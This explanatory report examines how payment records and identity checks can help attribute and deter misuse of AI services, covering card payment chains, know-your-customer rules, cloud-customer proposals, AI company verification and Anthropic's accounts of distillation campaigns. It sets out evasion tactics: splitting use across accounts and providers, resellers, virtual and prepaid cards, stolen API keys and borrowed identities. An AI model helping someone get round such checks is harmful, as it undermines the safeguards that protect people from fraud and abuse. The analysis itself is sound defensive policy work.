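# Following payments to attribute and deter misuse of AI services

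## How AI services are paid for and what the payment records show

Most of the strongest AI models are commercial services. A user opens an account with the company that runs the model and pays a monthly subscription, or pays by usage for access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. People who prefer to run a model themselves often rent machines from a compute provider, such as a cloud company. Some customers misuse these services to write phishing messages or malware, make fake nude pictures of real people, or covertly collect a model's outputs in bulk to train a rival (illicit distillation).

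Most people who misuse AI services have to pay somebody for access first. Police and banks have long followed money to find offenders, and a payment for AI leaves a similar trace because several companies record it and at least one of them has usually checked its customer's identity. Investigators might use those records to identify who is behind misuse, and the risk of being identified might deter some people. How realistic these uses are depends largely on which company holds which record.

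### Two flows of money

In the simpler case, the misuser buys API access from an AI company, or computing power from a cloud company, and uses it, for example, to run a scam. The misuser is then one of a great many customers who pay the seller by card.

Other misusers are sellers themselves. A nudify service (a site or app that uses AI to make fake nude images of real people, usually without their consent) collects money from its customers. So does a reseller, which buys or steals model access and passes it on. These businesses often pay for AI as well, so one operation can leave records of both the payments it receives and the payments it makes. But a misuser who steals an API key, the secret code a provider uses to identify which account to bill, pays the provider nothing, and the payment record leads to the victim of the theft.

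Sellers are more exposed than buyers, because a business that takes cards needs a bank willing to collect the payments. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied how sellers of counterfeit medicines and software got paid, and placed orders themselves to see which banks handled the money. The seller's bank (the acquiring bank) has to cover refunds if the seller disappears, so it assesses the business beforehand and charges for the risk. In 2012, a low-risk shop might pay under 2% of its revenue for card processing, while a firm catering to high-risk sellers might charge 10% or more. Such firms also commonly held back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. Somebody therefore keeps a file on the seller, but the file can be false. McCoy and colleagues describe intermediaries who register shell companies and run other merchants' sales through them.

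### A 20-dollar purchase of API credit

A small purchase is a normal way to start using an AI service. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts new API accounts on prepaid billing, with a minimum purchase of $5 and a default of $10. According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, most organisations that use its Claude models through the API also prepay, and they can spend the credit immediately.

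McCoy and colleagues count at least five parties to a card transaction: the cardholder, the issuing bank that provided the card, a card network such as Visa, the acquiring bank, and the merchant (here the AI company). A payment processor such as Stripe commonly sits between the merchant and the acquiring bank. The purchase then goes like this:

1. The buyer types the card number, expiry date and security code into a form, sometimes with a name and billing address.
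2. The processor passes the card details and the price to the acquiring bank.
3. The opening digits of the card number identify the issuing bank, and the acquiring bank sends it an authorisation request through the card network.
4. The issuing bank considers the amount, the money available, the country and a code for the merchant's line of business. The merchant can also pay for a check of whether the street address and postcode match the bank's records.
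5. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the $20 aside and the answer travels back along the same path. The AI company adds the credit to the account.
6. Later, perhaps a day afterwards, a batch settlement moves the money from the issuing bank to the acquiring bank.

The AI company does not receive a verified name at any step. Stripe's *The Card object*, a technical reference for merchants, lists what a merchant can look up afterwards: the card's brand, country, last four digits and expiry date, and whether it is a credit, debit or prepaid card. The name and address fields can be empty. The address check returns pass, fail, unavailable or unchecked, and even a pass confirms only that the buyer knew the right address.

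The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, revised its rule on payment information, Recommendation 16, in June 2025. The revision is meant to make payment messages show more clearly who is sending and receiving money, but it exempts card purchases of goods and services from most of the requirements (FATF 2025). Under the *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, released for comment in June 2026, the card number must accompany the purchase and the name and location of both banks must be available on request, but the buyer's name can stay with the issuer (FATF 2026). Topping up a balance counts as a purchase when the customer can spend the money only with that merchant, as with a transit operator or a media subscription. Prepaid API credit seems to fit that description. FATF expects countries to have the revised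 rule fully in place by the end of 2030.

| Party | What it records about the $20 purchase | Does it know a verified name? |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Account details as the buyer gave them, use of the model, time and amount, a partial card number | Not from the payment, though it may run its own identity check |
| Payment processor | Card number or a token for it, amount, the merchant's details | The merchant's, not the buyer's |
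| Acquiring bank | Card number, amount, the merchant or the processor that signed it up | The merchant's or processor's, not the buyer's |
| Card network | Card number, amount, both banks | The banks' only |
| Issuing bank | The cardholder's file, plus merchant, time and amount | Usually the cardholder's |

Because payment information is split as the table shows, the AI company can see that an account is producing malware but cannot tell from the payment whose account it is, while the issuing bank has the name but sees an unremarkable $20 charge. Jessen (2025), in *Pay Cashless and Be Clueless About Your Data?*, followed payment data along the European card chain and used a French regulator's three categories: data needed for the payment itself, data about what the customer bought, and data about the customer's behaviour. An issuing bank mostly has the first kind, together with its customer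 file. An online merchant may collect all three.

### Why the issuing bank knows the name

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are identity checks that a firm makes before or while serving a customer. They are part of anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require financial firms to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the US government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), sets the minimum for US banks. Before opening an account, a bank must normally obtain the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number. For credit cards, it may get these details from a third party instead of the customer.

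The bank must then verify the identity within a reasonable time. It can use documents such as a driver's licence, or compare the customer's details with records from a credit agency or public database. The law requires only a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows the customer's true identity, so a good forgery could pass. The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes, so the name should still be on file long after the purchase.

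If the bank sees something that may involve crime, it can file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities. In the United States, these reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN (2026) says the monitoring is meant to produce useful information for law enforcement and national security agencies. *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, gives a figure of 4.8 million reports for fiscal 2025. *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) describes heavy use of bank filings by US tax-crime investigators. That use is weaker evidence of the filings' value than it may seem, because an investigator can look up filings about someone who is already a suspect.

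A single $20 payment to an AI company probably won't prompt a report, because the amount and merchant are ordinary and the evidence of misuse is on the AI company's servers. Reports seem more promising against misusers who sell, because a bank can notice when a new company with no obvious product starts taking thousands of card payments. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, describes proposals to give cloud and AI companies similar duties. Cloud companies would keep records and risk profiles of the developers who rent their machines. AI companies would verify users of dangerous capabilities, watch for suspicious patterns and file reports. The advantage is that the company that can see the misuse would report it, but a person's verified name would then be stored with their conversations with a model.

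### From a card number to a person

An investigator who starts from misuse of a model will usually go to the AI company first. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a subpoena is enough to obtain a subscriber's name, address, session times, network address and means of payment, including any card or bank account number. The content of customers' messages has stronger protection. OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent from US authorities for account data, and a warrant or equivalent for content. Its users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland are customers of an Irish company, and authorities outside Ireland generally have to request data from that company through government-to-government channels. On a valid request from US authorities, OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days and then for another 90. Without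 such a request, the AI company's records may disappear years before the bank's.

These requests are becoming more common. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content data, which includes payment information and transaction history. It disclosed data in 146 cases, covering 307 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 620 such requests for the first half of 2026. The figures cover government requests of all kinds, and many may concern crimes that didn't involve the model.

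The investigator next needs to approach the issuing bank, but may not yet know which bank that is. If the AI company kept only the last four digits of the card number, the investigator needs the processor or acquiring bank to supply the rest. The opening digits identify the issuer, but FATF notes that the card networks' official directories of those digits are not public. The acquiring bank can look up the issuer or ask the card network. Sometimes the digits identify a bank, but the customer file is held by a financial technology company that issues cards under the bank's licence. FATF expects the bank to refer the investigator to that company. The investigator can serve a subpoena, or its foreign equivalent, only after identifying the firm that has the customer's name.

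The name on a payment record belongs to the account holder, who may not be the person who typed the prompts. The card could be stolen, and Jessen notes that people also pay for others in their household. Connecting the cardholder to the misuse then requires evidence from network addresses, session times and the messages themselves.

An AI company doesn't need a legal request to check whether two of its customers are using the same card. Stripe gives each card number a "fingerprint", a code that stays the same each time the number appears, and merchants can compare these codes. Gr4vy, another payments company, generates its fingerprints with a keyed hash, a function that combines the card number with a secret key and always returns the same code for the same pair. Nobody without the key can reproduce the code, and fingerprints from different systems can't be compared. Stripe (2026), in notes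 on a related payout feature, likewise describes the fingerprint as specific to the merchant. Two AI companies could therefore charge the same card without either noticing. A card in a phone wallet can also produce a different fingerprint from the same card entered by hand.

### Virtual cards, invoices and cryptocurrency

A virtual card is a card number without a physical card, often issued for one purpose or a short time. The purchase follows the same six steps, but the buyer can use a new number for each account, so the AI company's card fingerprints no longer match. The issuer still knows that all the numbers belong to one customer. Virtual cards therefore hinder an AI company trying to connect accounts more than they hinder police trying to find a name, provided the issuer checked the customer's identity. That condition is least likely to hold for prepaid cards. FATF warns that issuers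 sometimes do no customer checks on prepaid cardholders, that one registration can cover several cards, and that the cards can end up with people the issuer doesn't know.

Larger customers of AI and cloud companies often pay by invoice. At Anthropic, the sales team arranges for the customer to use the API all month and get a bill through Stripe at the end. Anthropic emails these invoices to a registered billing address. A supplier that bills in arrears is extending credit, so it has a commercial reason to find out whether the customer exists. Its records point to an organisation from the start, but they may not show who owns it. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently ended the requirement for US companies to report their owners to it, and announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported. An investigator with an invoice to a US shell company therefore has to get the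 owners' names elsewhere, for instance from the company's bank.

Cryptocurrency payments don't involve an issuing bank. For example, CheapestInference, a small vendor, sells model access from $10 and accepts cards or USDC, a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar (*Credits (Pay-as-you-go)*). When a customer pays in cryptocurrency, the seller can see the sending address, the amount and the time, and so can everyone else, because the ledger is public. These records can be linked to a name only if the coins passed through a company that identifies its customers, and blockchain tracing is largely an attempt to find that company.

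US regulators have recently dropped several plans to collect more identifying information about payments. *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) reported in October that FinCEN had abandoned a proposed rule on mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide where they came from. It also dropped a 2020 proposal on wallets that people control themselves rather than through a company. According to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers and to apply the requirement to cryptocurrency.

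### Attribution, deterrence and displacement

Attribution means working out who is behind an activity. Payment evidence can support it at three levels:

- **Linking accounts to each other.** A shared card fingerprint can do this, and the AI company needs nobody's help.
- **Identifying an organisation.** An invoice or a seller's merchant account may name a company, with the risk that the company is a shell.
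- **Naming a person.** For card payments this generally takes the issuer's customer file, a legal request, and something that ties the cardholder to the keyboard.

How much attribution is needed depends on its purpose. An AI company can ban a group of accounts based only on the links between them, but a prosecutor has to identify a person.

Deterrence prevents misuse by raising what the misuser expects to lose. In a simple model, a misuser goes ahead when *b* > *c* + *pL*, where *b* is the expected gain, *c* is the cost of access (including any disguise), *p* is the chance of identification and *L* is the loss that would follow. Identity checks mainly raise *c*. Better tracing raises *p*, which has little effect if *L* is close to zero, as it may be for someone whose government won't cooperate with investigators.

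Misusers can choose among routes, and tend to pick the one with the lowest *c* + *pL*. Suppose (with invented numbers) that new checks at one AI company raise the total from $50 to $500, while a reseller offers the same model for $60. The misuser can switch to the reseller, so their costs rise by only $10. This is displacement, in which misuse moves to another account, seller, payment method or model instead of stopping. To the first company, it looks the same as deterrence because the bad accounts disappear either way.

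Displacement can still be expensive. McCoy and colleagues point out that a seller can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but a seller who loses a banking relationship may have hundreds of thousands of dollars in revenue held back and need weeks to set up a new one. A buyer who loses a $20 API balance has much less at stake.

The evidence comes from several kinds of sources. AI companies' abuse reports can show which payment traces helped them connect accounts, but the companies choose what to publish and can't report misuse they never noticed. Criminal and civil cases can show the whole route from a transaction to a named defendant, but they will over-represent careless people and cooperative jurisdictions. Estimates of sellers' earnings indicate whether there is enough money to be worth pursuing, but usually not who received it. When a payment company drops a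 seller, researchers can compare traffic or sales before and after. This is about the closest they can get to a direct test of displacement, as long as they also look at where the customers went. Finance has the longest record with identity checks and transaction monitoring, and researchers can test the checks by trying to get past them. Those results should carry over best to the parts of the AI trade that depend on the same banks, and less well to an AI company checking a $20 top-up.

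## Identity checks on buyers of AI models and computing power

A card payment doesn't give an AI company its customer's verified name, but the company can ask for one. OpenAI and Anthropic now do this with some customers, and US policymakers have spent years on plans to make cloud companies do it. The checks might let a company that sees misuse connect it to a name, and might make each new account more expensive for a misuser. Both benefits depend on checking the right people. The government plans mostly cover people who rent computing power, while most misuse comes from people who use a finished model.

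### Egan and Heim's plan for the largest cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require bank-style KYC checks on customers who rent enough chips to train a leading AI model. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on these customers. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, but a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time.

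The scheme would apply above a threshold measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, and can convert them roughly as follows:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × FLOP per second per chip

Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold for checks at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of 2023. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so the checks would have affected only a handful of models. They expected training runs to keep doubling in size every 6 to 12 months. At that rate, training runs would grow 8 to 64 times larger in three years, and a threshold kept at the 2023 level would by now cover far more developers than Egan and Heim intended. More efficient training methods also let developers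 build equally dangerous models with less computation, so a fixed threshold could miss some of those models. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with the industry.

A provider can't always know in advance how much computing power a customer will use. Egan and Heim suggested warning customers at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off anyone who reaches it without completing the checks. They expected few borderline cases. A customer at this scale needs thousands of chips and spends tens of millions of dollars, which usually means negotiating with a sales team, and most other customers come nowhere near the threshold.

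For customers above the threshold, a provider would have to:

- Identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least 25% of it), and check their details against official registries.
- Ask what the computing is for and whether the customer is subletting it, then watch for use that doesn't fit, such as a customer who planned to run a model but seems to be training one.
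- Keep records of the customers it served and the customers it refused.
- Report customers who match a high-risk profile to the government. Warning signs could include a place on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than current leading models need.

The scheme uses payment evidence directly by treating unclear funding as another possible warning sign. The provider could require the customer to explain where the money came from, and cut off access if they don't.

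The provider would not look at the customer's code or data. Some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing, which makes looking technically impossible, and Egan and Heim thought that chip-hours, chip types and the way the chips are networked would usually be informative enough. The cloud company would therefore have good documentation of the customer's identity but little idea whether the customer was doing anything wrong, which is the opposite of the position of an AI company that sells API access.

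Egan and Heim expected evasion because it had happened in banking. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. A developer could likewise divide a project among several cloud companies. If three providers each supplied a third of the threshold amount, none would reach even the 50% warning. Egan and Heim proposed that providers compare customers, perhaps with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they share without revealing the others. Competition law might restrict this, so the pair asked for official guidance. Splitting also has a technical drawback, since developers prefer to train on one large cluster of chips with fast connections.

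Their remedy for shell companies has held up less well, because they hoped for help from a requirement, since abolished, that US companies report their owners to FinCEN. Without it, a provider would have to ask the customer who owns it and would have less information to check the answer against.

They also thought the scheme would need real penalties. US regulators didn't enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, although customers also became more evasive.

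Egan and Heim deliberately left out inference (running a finished model) and smaller models, even though some smaller models already raised concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They thought a threshold low enough to include every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. That seems right for a scheme meant to monitor the development of leading models. But writing phishing messages, making nude images and illicit distillation all rely on inference, so the scheme would do little about most of the misuse that AI companies deal with.

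### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2021, President Trump's Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of US cloud companies. It was aimed at hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can obtain the records. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

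*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that handles export controls, set out how the department would carry out both orders. The rule would apply to US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. The definition includes free trials, small virtual servers and proxy services that relay internet traffic. US resellers would have the same duties as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of US companies would not. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure includes every US telecommunications reseller, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

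What the provider must do depends on the customer:

| Customer | Provider's duty |
|---|---|
| Anyone opening an account | Collect name, address, email, telephone number, network addresses, and the means and source of payment |
| Foreign person or company | Also verify the customer's identity and that of any foreign beneficial owner |
| Foreign person or company training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity | Also report the training run, the customer's identifying details and the means and source of payment to Commerce |

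The reporting duty is limited to large training runs, but the identity checks would apply to every foreign customer, including one who rents a single cheap server for a week. The checks would therefore reach much further than Egan and Heim's scheme. Egan and Heim had suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks on cloud customers in general under Trump's order and thorough checks above the threshold.

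Commerce borrowed the "reasonable belief" standard from the banking rules, but its proposal is less strict in other respects. Commerce decided not to require national identification numbers, and providers would keep records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account, while banks must keep them for five. Providers would need a procedure for legitimate customers who fail the check. Each year, they would report to Commerce how often they had been unable to verify a foreign customer and what they did in those cases.

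This rule gives payment details more weight than most descriptions of identity checks do. When Commerce first asked for views in 2021, commenters reported that cloud companies had no uniform set of customer data but normally required an email address and a payment method. For many companies, the rule would turn payment details they already hold into a standard record. A provider with both an identity document and a payment record can compare them, and might notice one card paying for several supposedly unrelated customers, or a customer whose card comes from a different country than their passport. Either could be a reason to look more closely, though it wouldn't prove misuse.

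The rule's most obvious weakness is that providers need not verify Americans. Providers have to decide who is American mainly from details the customer supplies, so a foreigner planning misuse might avoid the check with a US address, network connection and prepaid card. Commerce asked commenters whether the required details would be enough to distinguish Americans from foreigners. Some commenters had already objected in 2021 that malicious hackers know how to get around identity verification.

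Commerce also proposed that US providers would have to end their relationship with a foreign reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller wasn't running proper checks. If Commerce found a pattern of malicious use, it could order US providers to restrict or refuse accounts for particular foreign persons or for customers from a whole country. Commenters warned that such orders might send many foreign customers to cloud companies outside the US, which would leave US investigators with fewer records.

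The comment period ended on April 29, 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert policy tracker, lists the consultation as still being processed. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, describes the rule as proposed but not enacted.

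The legal basis has also shrunk. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, removing the instruction to make providers report large training runs and police their foreign resellers. Trump's own 2021 order is still in force, and in March 2026 the White House extended the national emergency behind it beyond April 1, 2026. Commerce therefore still seems to have the authority to require checks on foreign cloud customers, but almost six years after the 2021 order, those checks remain a proposal.

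### Why checks on cloud customers miss most misuse

Even a final rule would seem to leave out ordinary API customers. IaaS lets customers run whatever software they choose, whereas API customers send requests to a model that the AI company has chosen and installed. If the AI company rents its machines, it is the cloud company's customer, and the cloud company has no record of an API customer who uses the model to write phishing messages.

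A lower computing threshold wouldn't solve this. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated 2.5 million times as much as a $20 top-up, and a threshold low enough to cover the top-up would cover practically everyone. Misusers can also split API use much more easily than training. Chips that train a model together need fast connections between them, but a thousand accounts can each send a thousandth of the requests with no technical penalty. Even illicit distillation, which involves a large total volume of requests, can be split this way, and reseller networks can do the splitting for their customers.

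Cloud checks would be more useful against people who run their own AI services. A foreign operator of a nudify site may rent servers to host an image model. Under the 2024 rule, the cloud provider would have the operator's verified identity and payment details, and an investigator who had traced the site to its server could ask for them.

### Bills of 2026

The Remote Access Security Act is the US bill that bears most directly on cloud customers. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat the sale of cloud computing as an export. The Act would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology, issue licences for it and penalise violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and another law firm, Latham & Watkins, later described it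 as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee. A cloud company can't tell whether a customer needs a licence without knowing who the customer is, so the Act would probably lead to identity checks in practice.

Whether the Remote Access Security Act would affect API customers depends on which version becomes law. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), so a developer could escape it by training on a managed platform instead of renting machines directly. The House text also covers software that customers use remotely, which IAPS thinks could give Commerce clear authority over access to US AI models. Export controls could then cover API purchases, but they are poorly suited to dealing with a domestic scammer.

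Other proposals of 2026 concern different people or ask for less:

- Senator Mark Warner's July package would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models at least 21 days before release, and would make large data centres disclose their use of electricity and water. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes duties on developers and data-centre operators, with no checks on the people who buy from them.
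- Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help counter foreign distillation campaigns. Guidance might encourage AI companies to identify their customers better, but it wouldn't oblige them to.
- A bill on AI companions would require providers to establish that users are adults, by government ID or another reliable method, and to freeze existing accounts until they do. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* notes that this would probably push chatbot companies towards identity verification.

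The companion bill could subject far more ordinary people to identity checks than any of the cloud proposals. But its purpose is to keep children out, and a company can confirm that somebody is over 18 without keeping a record of who they are. The bill would help with attribution only if the company chose a method that recorded names.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Checks by AI companies can be linked much more directly to misuse, because the same company can see both the identity record and what the account does. OpenAI introduced its Verified Organization process in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), verification gives API customers access to advanced models and some additional capabilities. Someone at the organisation must present a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI supports its API, and OpenAI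 limits how many organisations one ID can verify.

The limit on reusing an ID may be the most important part for deterrence. Because of it, a banned customer who wants a new account needs another person's identity document, or somebody willing to take the check for them, rather than just a new email address and perhaps a new virtual card. But the ID belongs to a person, so it is little evidence that the organisation behind the account is real.

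OpenAI compares the document with the account and organisation details, and with a selfie if the customer submits one. It rejects expired, damaged or altered documents. It also rejects scans and screenshots, which should make it harder to reuse images from a data leak. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company occasionally asks other users for a government ID too, and that it can't make exceptions.

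Anthropic's checks, which it began rolling out in 2026, depend more on circumstances. *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company is introducing them for "a few use cases". Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during a routine integrity check, or as part of another safety or compliance measure. Users need a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital licences, or student or employee cards. A contractor, Persona, carries out the check, which typically takes less than five minutes.

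Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic also says it will share identity data when valid legal process requires it. An investigator might therefore get the name on a verified account from the AI company without first finding the issuing bank. This is an improvement over the payment trail, but it doesn't prove who typed the prompts.

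Identity documents could also be better than cards for linking accounts, because a new card number is far easier to get than a new passport. It isn't clear whether Anthropic uses them this way. The company promises to use verification data only to confirm who somebody is, which may or may not allow it to compare documents across accounts.

A user who fails the identity check can try again several times and then ask Anthropic for help. Anthropic may still ban a verified account if its user repeatedly violates policy, signed up from an unsupported location, or is under 18. Anthropic gives no figures for how many people it checks, how many fail, or how much misuse the checks prevent. Even complete figures would be hard to interpret, because someone who gives up when asked for a passport could be a scammer or an ordinary customer who doesn't want to share it.

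A misuser who knows that OpenAI requires verification for certain models can use its other models if they are good enough. Anthropic's checks are less predictable and so harder to plan around, but a misuser whose behaviour looks normal may never face one.

### Trusted access for cyber and biology

Security researchers and criminals can both want a working attack on a piece of software, and a vaccine developer may ask some of the same questions as someone planning to release a pathogen. AI companies have responded with trusted-access programmes, which relax a model's restrictions for vetted professionals but keep them tight for the general public. These programmes select customers by the capability they want, while Egan and Heim's scheme selects them by how much computing they rent.

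A passport isn't enough for this purpose, since somebody with a valid one may still intend to cause harm. The AI company also needs to know where the applicant works, what the work involves, and ideally who at the institution will take responsibility for it. Payment records can help a little. A contract and monthly invoices with a known hospital or security firm are better evidence of a professional purpose than a prepaid card, although an independent researcher may have no such contract or invoices.

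Because relatively few people need these capabilities, an AI company can spend hours reviewing each application, which it could never do for a customer paying $20. But the programme protects only as much as the restrictions on the general model do, because a misuser who can trick that model into giving the same help has no reason to apply. Trusted accounts also attract thieves, since a stolen API key may come with permission to do dangerous things.

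### What checks do to a misuser's profits

A simple model shows why identity checks might deter misuse and why they probably won't do it alone. Suppose a misuser earns *r* dollars a day from an account, pays *c* dollars to set it up, and faces a probability *q* each day that the company will ban it. If the account still earns money on the day of the ban, its expected life in days is

1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … = 1/*q*

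and the expected profit is *r*/*q* − *c*. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Case | *r* | *c* | *q* | Expected life | Profit per account | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 | $20 | 0.1 | 10 days | $30 | $3 |
| Detection doubles | $5 | $20 | 0.2 | 5 days | $5 | $1 |
| Set-up cost doubles | $5 | $40 | 0.1 | 10 days | $10 | $1 |
| Both double | $5 | $40 | 0.2 | 5 days | −$15 | −$3 |

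In this example, misuse becomes unprofitable only when better detection is combined with a more expensive set-up. The last column applies to a misuser who replaces every banned account. Profit per day is *r* − *qc*, so doubling *q* has the same effect as doubling *c*. Identity checks are therefore of little use to a company that rarely catches anyone. If *q* is only 0.01, a $40 set-up cost reduces the misuser's profit by 40 cents a day.

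Under this model, people who earn little per account are likely to leave first, because misuse becomes unprofitable when *qc* is greater than *r*. An account that costs $40 to set up and earns $50 a day recovers its cost on the first day, so no ban rate can make it unprofitable. Resellers weaken the effect further by spreading the set-up cost across customers. When 20 customers share a $40 account, the check costs each of them $2.

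So far the model treats an identity check only as an expense. For misusers who use their own passports, the risk of being found by the authorities may matter more. Suppose a verified account carries a 1% chance of a penalty that is as bad for the misuser as losing $10,000. The expected loss is $100, which is more than the profit in any row of the table. But a misuser who buys a verified account from a stranger mostly avoids that loss and pays only the purchase price. The same check could therefore strongly deter a careless amateur but be only a small business expense for a professional. The size of that expense depends on how easily professionals can borrow or forge identities.

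The model fits state-backed buyers badly. An intelligence agency may not care whether an account makes money, so *r* doesn't describe what it gains. It can pay almost any plausible set-up cost and may be able to supply genuine documents in false names. Checks might slow such a buyer down or reveal a pattern across accounts, but they are unlikely to deter it.

A ban comes too late to stop a one-off user, because someone who wants a single fake image or set of instructions gets the whole benefit in the first session. Only an identity check before access, or a refusal by the model, can prevent the misuse. The check might work rather well on these users, since many of them won't go to the trouble of obtaining a false identity for one request.

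The most serious limit comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. A user with suitable hardware can run such a model without an account and can alter it to remove its safety training. There is no purchase to trace and no company that can ban the user, so *q* is zero. Users may have to rent chips to run larger open models, which would give the compute provider a payment record. But a small operation running a model would stay far below Egan and Heim's threshold, and the cloud company generally wouldn't see the misuse.

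Checks at AI companies therefore can't do much to prevent misuse that open models already support well, because misusers can switch to those models. Where only a closed model has a dangerous capability, checks can still delay misuse until open models catch up. That favours the strictest checks for the newest and most capable models and lighter checks for older ones, where requiring a passport would mostly inconvenience legitimate customers.

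## What AI companies' abuse reports show about payment evidence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google investigate misuse of their models and publish some of their findings. Their investigators can compare an account's payment details with its prompts, network addresses and sign-up information, which outsiders can't do without a legal request. If payments were a reliable way to identify misusers, the published cases would probably show it. Of the three companies, Anthropic writes the most about payments. It describes one case in which payment details helped link accounts, but none in which it says they revealed the name of an organisation or person.

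### Shared payment methods in the DeepSeek case

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of illicit distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers that open accounts in bulk.

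DeepSeek was responsible for more than 150,000 of those exchanges. Its accounts had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic took this combination as a sign that somebody was spreading one job across many accounts to get more done and avoid notice, so payment evidence helped to link the accounts. A card fingerprint could reveal this kind of sharing, but Anthropic doesn't say how it compared the payments, how many accounts shared a payment method, or whether it would have found the group without payment evidence.

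Anthropic says it traced a group of suspicious accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek using request metadata, the information that accompanies a request in addition to the prompt. It doesn't say which metadata it used. If that is right, the company identified individual people without needing a cardholder's name or a bank's help.

Anthropic mentions no payment evidence for the other two developers, Moonshot and MiniMax. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for over 3.4 million exchanges, and the variety of account types made it harder to recognise them as one operation. Anthropic identified Moonshot from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It identified MiniMax, which had over 13 million exchanges, from metadata and technical infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. The one reported payment link concerns DeepSeek,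 which accounted for only about 1% of the total exchanges. Anthropic's list of the evidence it used across all three campaigns includes network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and tips from other companies, but not payments.

A shared payment method is also weaker evidence when a reseller is involved. A reseller might pay for hundreds of accounts with the same few cards, so a match would show that the accounts share a reseller but not that they share a user. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Investigators need evidence like the identical request patterns in the DeepSeek case to work out which accounts in such a network are doing the same job.

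### Virtual cards in the Alibaba campaign

Seven months later, Anthropic described a much larger campaign whose operators had made their payments harder to connect. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers operations, from hacking to weapons design, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so they are good evidence that a method of evasion exists but not of how common it is.

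Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba ran the largest distillation attack it has measured. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account.

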